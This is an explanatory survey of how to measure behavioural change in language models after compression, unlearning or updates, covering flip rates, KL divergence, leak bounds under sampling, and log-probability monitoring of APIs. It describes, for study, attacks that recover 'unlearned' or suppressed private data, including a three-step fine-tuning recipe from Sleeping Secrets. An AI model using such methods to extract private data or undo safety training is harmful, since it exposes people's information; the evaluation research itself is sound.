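The evidence that the changes made the models worse is less clear. GPT-4, as judge, scored the original Llama 2 70B at 7.43 out of 10 in conversation and its quantized versions between 6.80 and 7.23. But two quantized versions of the 13B model scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the judging. Noise of that size could also explain some of the apparent losses.

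### About one flip per unit of total variation

Felicio studied how the distance between two models' output distributions relates to flips, using 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included several types of quantization and pruning, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio compared each copy with its original by teacher forcing, on texts that included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and encyclopedia articles.

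The flip rate was nearly equal to the average total variation. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If compression moves 4% of the probability at an average position, the most probable token changes at about 4% of positions.

This means that greedy choices, counted over thousands of positions, can reveal how much probability compression has moved.

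The half-margin rule limits how many tokens can flip for a given total variation, but the median copy had only 16% of the flips that the limit allows, so the rule does not explain this result. The result must depend on how compression moves the probabilities and how many tokens are close to a tie.

Changing the temperature of both models doesn't change which tokens flip. As the temperature approaches zero, total variation at a position approaches 1 if the token flips and 0 if it doesn't, so the ratio approaches 1. Felicio found median ratios between 1.01 and 1.11 for temperatures from 0.25 to 2.

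### Why flips grow with the square root of KL divergence

The KL divergence has a less direct relationship with flips. In the refund example, moving different amounts of probability from "approve" to "refuse" gives:

| Probability moved | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

Each time the shift doubles, the KL divergence rises by a factor of about 3.5. The factor approaches 4 for very small shifts because the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when the distributions are equal, and near that minimum it grows roughly with the square of the shift, as most smooth curves do.

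Doubling a small change to the logits doubles how far the gap between the top two tokens moves, so the top token flips in about twice as many cases. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the flip rate grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. When Felicio fitted the exponent separately for each model and text collection, the averages for the five collections ranged from 0.48 to 0.53, close to the expected 0.5. The relationship held up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats, above which the flip rate grew faster.

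A large improvement in KL divergence can come with only a modest improvement in behavior. Some Gemma 3 models had extra training to prepare them for 4-bit storage. Their KL divergence from the original models was 43% to 71% lower than after ordinary 4-bit compression, but they had only 23% to 45% fewer flips.

### Comparing KL divergence across texts

If the chance of a flip at each position is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence there, two texts with the same average KL divergence can have different numbers of flips. Suppose one text has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 100 positions, and another has 1 nat at a single position and zero at the other 99. Both average 0.01 nats, but the square roots average 0.1 for the first text and 0.01 for the second, so the first should have ten times as many flips.

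Real texts differ in the same way. Most tokens in a mathematics solution are almost certain, so a few positions account for most of the divergence. Felicio divided the average square root of the per-token divergence by the square root of the average divergence. This ratio is 1 when the divergence is spread evenly and lower when it is concentrated in a few positions. It was 0.38 for school mathematics and 0.75 for encyclopedia text. The flip rate at an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats ranged from about 1.3% to 5.7%, depending on the model and the text.

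Felicio then compared pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, the one with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When they came from the same model and text, the one with more flips had the lower KL divergence in only 0.2% of pairs. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure within one experiment, but KL values from different experiments may not be comparable.

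### Predictions that failed

Felicio registered some predictions before collecting the data to test them, which makes them more convincing than patterns found afterwards. The first set concerned eight of the same models on a new kind of text, solutions to programming problems. As predicted, the exponent stayed near one half for all eight, and the ratio of flips to total variation stayed within the range seen before, 0.76 to 1.29. That range was wide, but the new ratios were all between 0.98 and 1.05.

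Three predictions about KL divergence did badly:

- Felicio predicted that every kind of alteration would fall within 5.5% of a single curve relating KL divergence to flips. This failed for all eight models, with one deviation of 43%.
- A prediction of how many flips a given KL divergence would produce, based on how evenly the divergence was spread, missed its 15% tolerance for five models.
- The relationship between KL divergence and total variation at individual tokens left its expected range for four.

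The first criterion was too strict, since only 38% of the earlier results would have met it. But the deviations on code were also about three times as large as before.

A second test used three new models and four kinds of text, and some predictions about total variation also failed. On code, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the lowest acceptable value of 0.99. Felicio also used the ratio from one kind of text to predict the flip rate on another. The median error was 9.5% to 15.6%, against a target of 10%, while the same method with KL divergence was off by 34% to 53%. Treating the flip rate and total variation as equal is therefore a good approximation for compressed models, but it doesn't always hold as closely as predicted.

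### When a change has a direction

Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general, and warns that the ratio "must be checked, not assumed" in that case. The closest case is the extra training of the Gemma models. The trained models' ratio of flips to total variation, measured against the original models, was 0.93 to 1.04 times that of ordinary compressed copies. But that training was meant to keep the models working after compression, not to give them new preferences.

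The ratio is close to one because compression acts much like random noise. Where the top two tokens had similar probabilities, compression moved probability away from the top token about as often as towards it (50.4% of the time in the median copy). Felicio also predicted the ratio by assuming independent random noise in the logits, using only the original model's probabilities and the size of each change. The typical error was about 4%.

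Training can push in one direction instead. Suppose a model answers many two-option questions, and its leads are spread evenly from 0 to 4 nats. The same shift of 0.5 nats on every question can have very different effects:

| Direction of the shift | Flip rate | Average total variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the leader on half the questions, away on the other half | 6.25% | 6.0% | 1.04 |
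| Away from the leader on every question | 12.5% | 6.7% | 1.86 |
| Towards the leader on every question | 0% | 5.3% | 0 |

The first row resembles compression. The second could happen if training discouraged a habit that the model had in every answer, and the third could happen if training strengthened such a habit. If a model already agrees with users on every question and training makes it more agreeable, a greedy test will show no change, however many questions it includes.

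A push towards one fixed option can produce an ordinary ratio. If that option leads on half the questions and trails by similar amounts on the rest, the result is the same as in the first row. The ratio also depends on how many questions are close to a tie. If none are, it can be zero even when a lot of probability moves. A low flip rate after training is therefore much weaker evidence that little has changed than one after compression.

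### Changed tokens and changed answers

The distance between token distributions can be large even when a model's answers have barely changed. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.40, and an update swaps the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes". The total variation between the old and new distributions is 0.40, but the probability of a positive answer is still 0.60. Qamar and colleagues prove that combining tokens into answers can lower total variation but never raise it.

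This matters for one of their most striking results. They compressed Teuken-7B, an open European model, to 4 bits and tested it on questions about everyday physical tasks. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.8% of the answers changed, but the total variation distance averaged 0.56. At first sight, this suggests that more than half of the model's probability moved with little effect on its answers.

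But Qamar and colleagues measured total variation only for the first token after the prompt, and scored the answers by the probabilities of whole phrases. Much of the 0.56 could come from a change in how the model starts a reply, such as opening with a space, a line break or a different word. The 0.56 is an upper limit on how much the distribution of answers shifted only if the first token determines the answer. If the answer depends on later tokens, the shift could be larger. The mismatch between the two measurements is also why these figures don't contradict Felicio's ratio, which compares flips and total variation at the same positions.

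Total variation was still useful for comparing methods. Two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same size and accuracy, but one had a total variation of 0.052 and the other 0.215. The second also changed more answers, 4.1% compared with 2.7%.

On one reading test in the same study, counting changed answers couldn't show what compression had done to two small models. Both models answered "True" to every question at every level of compression, so no answers changed and accuracy stayed at 62.2%, the share of questions for which "True" was correct.

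### What averages hide and what greedy answers hide

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) looked at whether quantization changes models' answers in tests of social bias. They made five quantized versions of each of ten models and gave all of them 13 sets of questions. For multiple-choice questions, they took the option with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's answer. For open questions, they decoded greedily.

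After quantization, 13% to 14% of responses on two multiple-choice tests and 21% on a set of conversations switched between biased and unbiased, even where the overall bias score showed no statistically significant change. The 21% figure is less reliable because another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each reply was harmful. When a person checked a sample of replies from other open-ended tests, only 64% of the changes Llama Guard had reported were real. Rounding errors alone can also make long greedily decoded texts diverge, so some of the changes in the conversations might have occurred without quantization.

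Quantization changed uncertain responses most often, as the half-margin rule would suggest. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, on a scale from 0 when one option has all the probability to 1 when all options are equally likely. On BBQ, a test that asks about people in ambiguous situations, quantization changed 21% of the responses with entropy above 0.66, 12% of those in the middle third of the scale and 6% of those in the lowest third. When they trained a small model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its responses changed. This suggests that uncertainty contributes to the changes, although the training may have altered other things too.

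Averages also stayed stable while bias fell for some groups and rose for others. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the share of biased responses fell by 10 percentage points on questions about short people and rose by 11 points on questions about Nigerians. The two largest changes that Hua and colleagues highlight, a fall of 14.1 points for short people and a rise of 18.6 for men, come from two different models. All four figures are the most extreme results among many groups, some with only 40 to 64 questions, so repeating the test would probably give smaller differences.

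Hua and colleagues found the flips by comparing the models' chosen answers, so anyone who kept those answers could have found them too. The flips weren't visible in the average because changes in opposite directions canceled out. These findings therefore don't show that greedy decoding misses changes in bias.

Comparing two models' greedy answers one by one won't reveal shifts in probability that leave the answers unchanged, but comparing the average probability of a biased answer can. A tester who wants to detect both these shifts and changes in the answers needs the probabilities, or many samples, for each question separately.

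### The direction and cost of a change

The distance between two output distributions doesn't show which outputs became more likely. Suppose a software agent assigns a probability of 0.80 to "answer", 0.10 to "ask the user first" and 0.10 to "delete the file". An update could move 0.10 from "answer" to either of the other two. Both changes have a total variation of 0.10 and a KL divergence of 0.038 nats, but the agent becomes twice as likely to delete the file in only one of them.

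A distance also doesn't measure how much a change matters. Felicio pruned Gemma 3 4B with two methods: magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, and Wanda, which also considers how active each weight's input usually is. On school mathematics, the two pruned models had the same KL divergence from the original, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate. But magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. The flip rate gives replacing "so" with "thus" in a solution the same weight as replacing a 7 with a 1.

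Nikolić and colleagues separate the number of changes from their direction with a simple formula:

new score = old score + (D / N) × (2f − 1)

Here N is the number of questions, D is the number that exactly one of the two models gets right, and f is the share of those D questions that the new model gets right. If N is 1,000 and D is 60, the new model's score is the same as the old model's when f is 0.5, 1.2 percentage points lower when f is 0.4, and 2.4 points higher when f is 0.7.

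The researchers tested 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a model for programming. Across all versions, a higher KL divergence went with a lower score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. In these versions, KL divergence still correlated with the number of disagreements with the original model (0.94 and 0.55), but not clearly with whether those disagreements were improvements.

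Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the correlation would not be significant, which makes the result look clearer than it is. A fairer definition, which included every version with at least 99% of the original's score, gave similar correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. With only about 20 versions of each model, the analysis could still have missed a moderate relationship.

They also tried using the KL divergence to choose between two compressed models on programming problems that only one of the two had solved. Picking the model with the lower divergence was right 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

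For someone studying preferences, a distance is most useful for finding the prompts on which a model has changed most. The log-odds of the options on those prompts can then show which options the model now favours more.

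## Unlikely answers that greedy decoding never shows

Some answers matter even if a model almost never gives them. A model that reveals a customer's password in one reply out of a hundred has a serious fault, but its most probable reply is harmless, so greedy decoding never exposes the password. The distance between two output distributions can also be small when the fault gets much worse. If the probability of revealing the password rises from 0.1% to 1%, the total variation distance may be as small as 0.009.

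### How small probabilities add up

If an answer has probability p in each sample, the probability that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it appears at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, because the chance that it appears in none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

| Probability per sample | Seen in 10 samples | Seen in 100 samples | Seen in 1,000 samples | Seen with greedy decoding |
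|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | never, if another answer leads |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | never, if another answer leads |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | never, if another answer leads |

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this relationship to estimate how many times a user would have to ask before a model reproduced a passage of its training text word for word. A tester can calculate this without drawing all those samples, by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens to get p and then putting p into the formula. Under greedy decoding, p can only be 0 or 1, as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) points out.

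The shortcut works for an exact text, but if a secret could appear in many wordings, the tester has to sample the model's replies and check each one.

### Why unlearning can pass a greedy test

Unlearning means training a model to lose specific knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons, while keeping its other abilities. Training a new model without the material would be the surest way, but this is usually too expensive. Developers instead continue training the existing model, using a "forget set" of material to remove and often a "retain set" of material to keep.

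Many unlearning methods work by making the correct answers less probable. Suppose a model initially gives the correct year, 2005, with probability 0.90. After unlearning, it gives 2004 with probability 0.50 and 2005 with probability 0.20. The model now passes a test that uses greedy decoding, because its most probable answer is wrong, but about one sample in five still gives the correct year.

In longer answers, one unlikely token can be all that stops greedy decoding from revealing the secret. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, looked at samples in which an unlearned model revealed the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. After the pound sign, "4" had a probability of only 0.18, but later digits had probabilities of 0.64 and 0.86. Greedy decoding picks a more likely token than "4", so it never reaches those later digits.

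Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, gave the first formal treatment of this problem. They sampled 1,024 answers per question and calculated upper bounds on how often a model leaks what it was supposed to forget.

### An upper bound on the leak probability

A test that finds no leaks doesn't show that the leak probability is zero. It does limit how high that probability could plausibly be:

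1. If the leak probability is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%.
3. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 samples, this is 2.95%.

If a hundred samples contain no leak, the leak probability could still be about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives a quick approximation of this figure.

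If the test does find leaks, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing that many or fewer. For s leaks in n samples, the bound is the value of p that solves:

P(0 leaks) + P(1 leak) + … + P(s leaks) = 0.05

where P(i leaks) = [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Scholten and colleagues calculate it from the beta distribution, which gives the same number, and use 99% confidence.

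| Leaks | Samples | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |

A test that finds no leaks is weak evidence that a user who asks as many times as the tester did won't see one. If the leak probability is 2.95%, another hundred samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one leak.

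A greedy answer provides no such bound because it isn't a random sample. If it doesn't contain the secret, no single wording of the secret can have a probability above 50%, but several wordings together can.

The bound also applies only to the prompt and sampling settings in the test. Scholten and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which discards the least probable tokens. If a secret can begin only with a discarded token, it will never appear in the test, but a user who samples from the full distribution could see it.

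Even a very low upper bound on the probability of a leak can be too high for a widely used model. If 10,000 samples contain no leak, the probability could still be 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 leaks in a billion similar requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore extrapolate from small tests. They estimate how likely each of many prompts is to produce an unwanted behavior, and find that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

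Researchers can also study a rare behavior by training a second model to produce it more often. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until the behavior appears and then fine-tuning the model on those samples.

### Harry Potter and the invented authors

Scholten and colleagues first tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the right keyword. With greedy decoding, the unlearning seemed to have worked, but the 99% upper bound on the leak probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

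With 1,024 samples, the bound exceeds 10% only if the model leaks in about 80 or more of them. The observed leak rates for these questions were therefore roughly 8% or higher, so a loose bound doesn't explain this result. But Scholten and colleagues did not test a model that had not been trained on the books, so it is unclear how many of the keywords such a model would have guessed.

They then turned to TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. They sampled 1,024 answers to one question from models trained with different unlearning methods. Some pairs of models had the same greedy score, but their sampled scores were distributed very differently. A result from one question shows that this can happen, but not how common it is.

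The same gap appeared outside unlearning. On 100 harmful requests, greedy decoding underestimated how often three small models would give toxic replies.

### Bounding partial leaks

A reply may reveal only part of a secret. For TOFU, Scholten and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer, in the same order. They then bounded the probability that the next answer would score above any chosen threshold:

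upper bound = share of samples above the threshold + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Here α is the accepted risk of error, such as 0.01 for 99% confidence. The second term comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of a sample can be from the true distribution. For 1,024 samples at 99% confidence, this term is 0.047. If 5% of the samples reproduce more than half of the reference answer, the probability that the next sample will too is at most 9.7%.

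This bound holds for every threshold at once, so a tester can choose the threshold after seeing the results. However, with 1,024 samples it can never fall below 4.7%, even if none of them leaks anything. When leaks are rare, choosing one threshold beforehand and using the binomial bound gives a much tighter limit, which would be 0.45% if no sample leaked anything.

### Lowering the entropy of forgotten topics

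As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues added a penalty for high entropy (probability spread over many possible next tokens) on the forget set, so that sampled answers would nearly always match the greedy one. They added a smaller term with the opposite sign to keep answers on other topics varied. They also set the temperature to zero when the most likely token's probability, averaged over a reply, was above 0.9.

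With a strong enough penalty, the variation in answers about the forgotten authors almost disappeared, and performance elsewhere did not consistently drop. But the penalty makes the greedy answer more representative of the model's answers and may not remove any knowledge. It therefore makes the model safer to sample from if the greedy answer is harmless, but makes a leak nearly certain if that answer contains the secret.

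### The most revealing of many answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that Scholten's measures describe a single answer, while a determined user can ask repeatedly. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, leak@k is the probability of at least one leak in k samples, averaged over the questions. They estimate it by drawing 200 answers per question and calculating the share of all possible groups of k of those answers that contain a leak.

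The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the formula at the start of this section converts a bound on one answer into a bound on k answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues' criticism of ROUGE-L is stronger. An answer that said an invented author of historical fiction writes "fantasy" scored 0.8 out of 1, because nearly all the other words matched. They instead used a language model trained to judge whether an answer implies the correct one.

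They tested many unlearning methods on three benchmarks: TOFU, a set of questions about BBC news articles called MUSE-News, and a set of questions about dangerous biology from WMDP. The methods below include GradDiff, which raises the model's loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, and NPO, which penalizes the model for giving forgotten answers a high probability relative to the original model. BLUR-NPO is a variant that treats forgetting and retaining as separate goals with different priorities. These are the shares of TOFU questions on which a small Llama model leaked the answer, with sampling at a temperature of 1 and no tokens removed:

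| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 25.2% | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

For every unlearned model, the average leak rate in a single sample is close to the greedy rate, because sampling adds leaks on questions with safe greedy answers and removes about as many on the other questions. With NPO, the 81% of questions with safe greedy answers leaked in 10.7% of samples, while the other 19% leaked in only 62.4%. A tester who compared only the averages could conclude that greedy decoding had missed no leaks.

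Under NPO, some questions also leaked often and others hardly ever. If every question had leaked with the average probability of 20.6%, 84% of them would have leaked at least once in eight samples, but only 47.6% did. The average leak rate is therefore a poor guide to how many questions will leak under repeated sampling.

The entropy penalty did slightly worse than NPO alone. This is evidence against the penalty but not a full test of the remedy, because the version Reisizadeh and colleagues describe lacks the temperature rule and the term that preserves variety on other topics. They also object to the idea because they think unlearning should keep answers diverse while ensuring that none of them leaks the unlearned information.

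Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose with the number of samples. This is expected because whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.2, a top-p of 0.2 removes every other token and sampling becomes greedy decoding. A company can protect its own service with a low top-p, but it can't control the settings of someone who has downloaded the model.

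Greedy decoding was still useful for comparing methods, though it poorly predicted how much any one method would leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the methods' ranking under greedy decoding mostly held at other settings and numbers of samples.

### A lucky guess or remaining knowledge

A model that has no information about an invented author may still output the right genre at least once in 128 tries. The last row of the table shows the size of this effect. The retrained model "leaked" on 62.2% of the questions, even though it was never trained on the answers it was supposed to forget.

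Grading mistakes add up in the same way. If the grading model wrongly flagged 0.75% of harmless answers as leaks, these mistakes alone would produce at least one "leak" in 128 samples on 62% of questions.

Single examples can therefore be misleading. Reisizadeh and colleagues show unlearned models that output the fact that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, would become route 669. One of 64 samples from the retrained model also gave 669. The number is easy to guess, so its appearance is weak evidence that any knowledge survived unlearning.

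The best control is a model retrained in the same way but without the material. The tester samples it equally often at the same settings and grades its answers by the same method. Only leakage above the retrained model's level is evidence of remaining knowledge. On TOFU, NPO leaked about 4 percentage points more than the retrained model with one sample, 10 more with eight and 12 more with 128. These differences are much smaller than NPO's raw scores. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model in all three cases.

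The retrained model had a lower leak rate than BLUR-NPO with greedy decoding (8.3% against 9.5%) but a higher one with sampling.

Leaking much less than the retrained model can be a problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, repeatedly samples a model's answers, adds the ones that leak to the forget set and trains the model again. It reduced leakage at 128 samples to 4.1% without hurting performance on the retain set. But a model that had never seen the material would sometimes guess correctly, so one that almost never does has learned to avoid the right answers. Someone could in principle identify a secret by noticing which plausible answer is missing.

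Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish removing the influence of particular data from removing a whole concept or ability. For removing data, the retrained model is the natural target, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that the unlearned model should resemble it internally as well as in its answers. For removing a concept or ability, the goal is no leakage at all, because a correct recipe for a weapon is dangerous whether the model memorized it or derived it.

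The control matters most for multiple-choice tests. WMDP questions have four options, so a model choosing at random would be right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. A score that rises with more samples is evidence of dangerous knowledge only if it rises faster than guessing would. NPO's score on WMDP stayed at 26% however many samples Reisizadeh and colleagues drew, but NPO had not selectively removed the dangerous knowledge. The model wrote gibberish when asked open questions, and it chose "I don't know" more than 90% of the time when that was offered as a fifth option.

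When retraining is too expensive, a tester can run the same test on similar material the model has never seen. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does this on a large scale to check that its method detects memorized passages and not lucky continuations. Luck is a less plausible explanation when the model produces a long passage rather than a short fact, or when the prompt doesn't hint at the answer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) scores how strongly the prompt hints at the personal data a model produces, since an email address may be easy to infer from a name.

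### Suppressed information that returns

Information that rarely appears in a model's answers can become common again after further training. Ataee and Triantafillou list studies in which "forgotten" knowledge returned after the model was trained on harmless data, compressed to fewer bits or trained for a single step.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues followed up their work on sampling in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026). They trained unlearned models on a small part of the forget set and measured, among other things, how closely the models' continuations matched the original news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100. NPO had lowered this score from 56.3 to 0.3, and 75 training steps raised it back to 41.5. They also trained small decoders to read answers from a model's internal activity, and these recovered information that the model's own answers no longer contained.

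*Sleeping Secrets* tests whether such a recovery is possible without any of the original data. Its authors trained six small models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Further training on Wikipedia text then made the models worse at recalling the addresses. To bring them back, the attack works as follows:

1. The model writes several possible addresses for each of a list of names.
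2. The attacker keeps the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token, without checking whether they are correct.
3. The attacker trains the model on those answers.

On 100 target addresses, greedy recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, with the largest increase in GPT-2 Medium, from 42% to 63%. Training on 50 randomly chosen answers from the same pool raised it to 53%, so a large part of the effect didn't depend on choosing the most probable answers. The attack also raised recovery to 57% when the training data contained invented names and no correct target addresses.

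Guessing could plausibly explain the gain, because the researchers derived the names from the addresses. A model could learn to turn "Alice Smith" into "alice.smith" without remembering anything about her. To test this, the researchers applied the same trained changes to a matching model that had never seen the 100 targets. That model got 13% right both before and after the changes, which suggests that the first model's gain depended on its earlier exposure to the targets.

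This control is good but not perfect, because the changes came from training the exposed model and may have suited the unexposed model less well. Running the whole attack separately on the unexposed model would have been a fairer comparison.

A second control replaced the addresses with random strings of 12 characters, which nobody could guess from a name. GPT-2 Medium's recall of these strings fell from 95% to 1% during the further training and stayed at 1% after the attack. So the attack seems to need both earlier exposure and a pattern that links the question to the answer.

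These results concern ordinary further training. When the researchers instead used NPO, an unlearning method, to suppress the addresses in GPT-2 Medium, the attack had almost no effect. Recovery went from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning and stayed at 32.0% after strong unlearning. They tested only one method on one small model, so the result doesn't show that unlearning generally prevents recovery.

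*Sleeping Secrets* measured recovery only with greedy decoding, so it isn't clear how probable the recovered addresses were before the attack. A further experiment suggests that sampling could already produce some of them. The experiment used GPT-2 Large and took the names from message headers instead of deriving them from the addresses. Greedy decoding recovered 29 of the 100 target addresses before the attack, but the answers the model wrote in the first step, mostly by sampling, already contained about 50 exact target addresses.

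## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose a model picks the safe option in 95 of 100 samples before an update and in 88 of 100 after it. The update may have made the model less likely to pick that option, or the difference may be due to chance. Log-probabilities have a milder form of this problem because they can vary slightly between identical requests on a live service.

A two-sample test measures how easily chance could explain a difference between two sets of outputs. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. Testers usually declare a change only when the p-value is below 5%, which means accepting a false alarm in about one in twenty comparisons where nothing has changed. A fall from 95 to 88 in 100 samples has a p-value of about 8%, so it doesn't meet that standard.

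### How many samples it takes

The probability that a test detects a real change of a given size is its power, and 80% is a common target. To detect a change from p to q with 80% power at the 5% level, a tester needs about this many samples from each version of the model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. For a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 140.

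| Probability before | Probability after | Shift in log-odds (nats) | Samples from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | −1.21 | about 140 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.75 | about 430 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.36 | about 2,200 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.40 | about 390 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.70 | about 2,300 |

A log-probability gives an option's probability directly, whereas a sample shows only which option came up that time. In the first row, the log-probability would be −0.05 before the update and −0.16 after it, apart from numerical noise, so two requests could replace about 280. Greedy decoding would miss this change.

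### Why log-probabilities fluctuate

The same rounding that can change greedy answers also makes log-probabilities fluctuate, because it depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that this order changes mainly because services process requests in batches, whose size varies with the number of people using the service. A common earlier explanation was that the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order. Hydari and Iqbal explain that even when the calculation is perfectly repeatable for a fixed batch, a user can get different numbers each time because other people's requests keep changing the batch.

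Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these fluctuations in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, repeating each prompt 50 times alongside other randomly chosen prompts. About 90% of the probabilities they recorded for the ten most likely tokens varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by around 5%. The 90% figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because most of those tokens had probabilities close to zero and had little room to vary. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more.

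The noise in the logits was about the same everywhere. The softmax turns a small change δ in a token's log-odds against all the others into a change of about p(1 − p)δ in its probability p. Noise of 0.1 nats therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.025, one of 0.95 by 0.005 and one of 0.999 by 0.0001. To make roughly the same allowance for noise on every question, a tester has to work in log-odds rather than probabilities.

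Larger batches produced more noise. All the tests used 16-bit arithmetic on a single chip, and a commercial service that spreads requests over many chips may be noisier.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test can separate a change from this noise without any assumption about the noise's shape. Suppose a tester reads one token's log-probability four times before an update and four times after it:

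- Before: −0.52, −0.50, −0.51, −0.49 (average −0.505)
- After: −0.56, −0.58, −0.55, −0.57 (average −0.565)

The averages differ by 0.06 nats. If the update had changed nothing, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight readings into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference as large as 0.06, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

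The test assumes that the readings would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. If the tester took the first four readings at night and the last four at midday, a difference in traffic could look like a change in the model.

### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a permutation test to monitor commercial services. (An API is the interface through which other software uses a model.) Their method works as follows:

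1. Send the model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the most probable tokens. Services that provide these return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request to collect a set of readings from each of two periods, such as ten from each.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest log-probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
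4. Average each token's log-probability within each period.
5. Find the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens.
6. Shuffle the readings between the two periods many times and repeat steps 4 and 5. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

If the log probabilities of three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.30 in the second, the absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and their mean, the result of step 5, is 0.15 nats.

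A prompt as simple as "x" can reveal a change in how a model answers, say, medical questions, because training and compression usually alter weights throughout the model. This slightly shifts the log-probabilities after almost any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens were only about one percentage point more accurate at detecting changes.

### How small a change the test can detect

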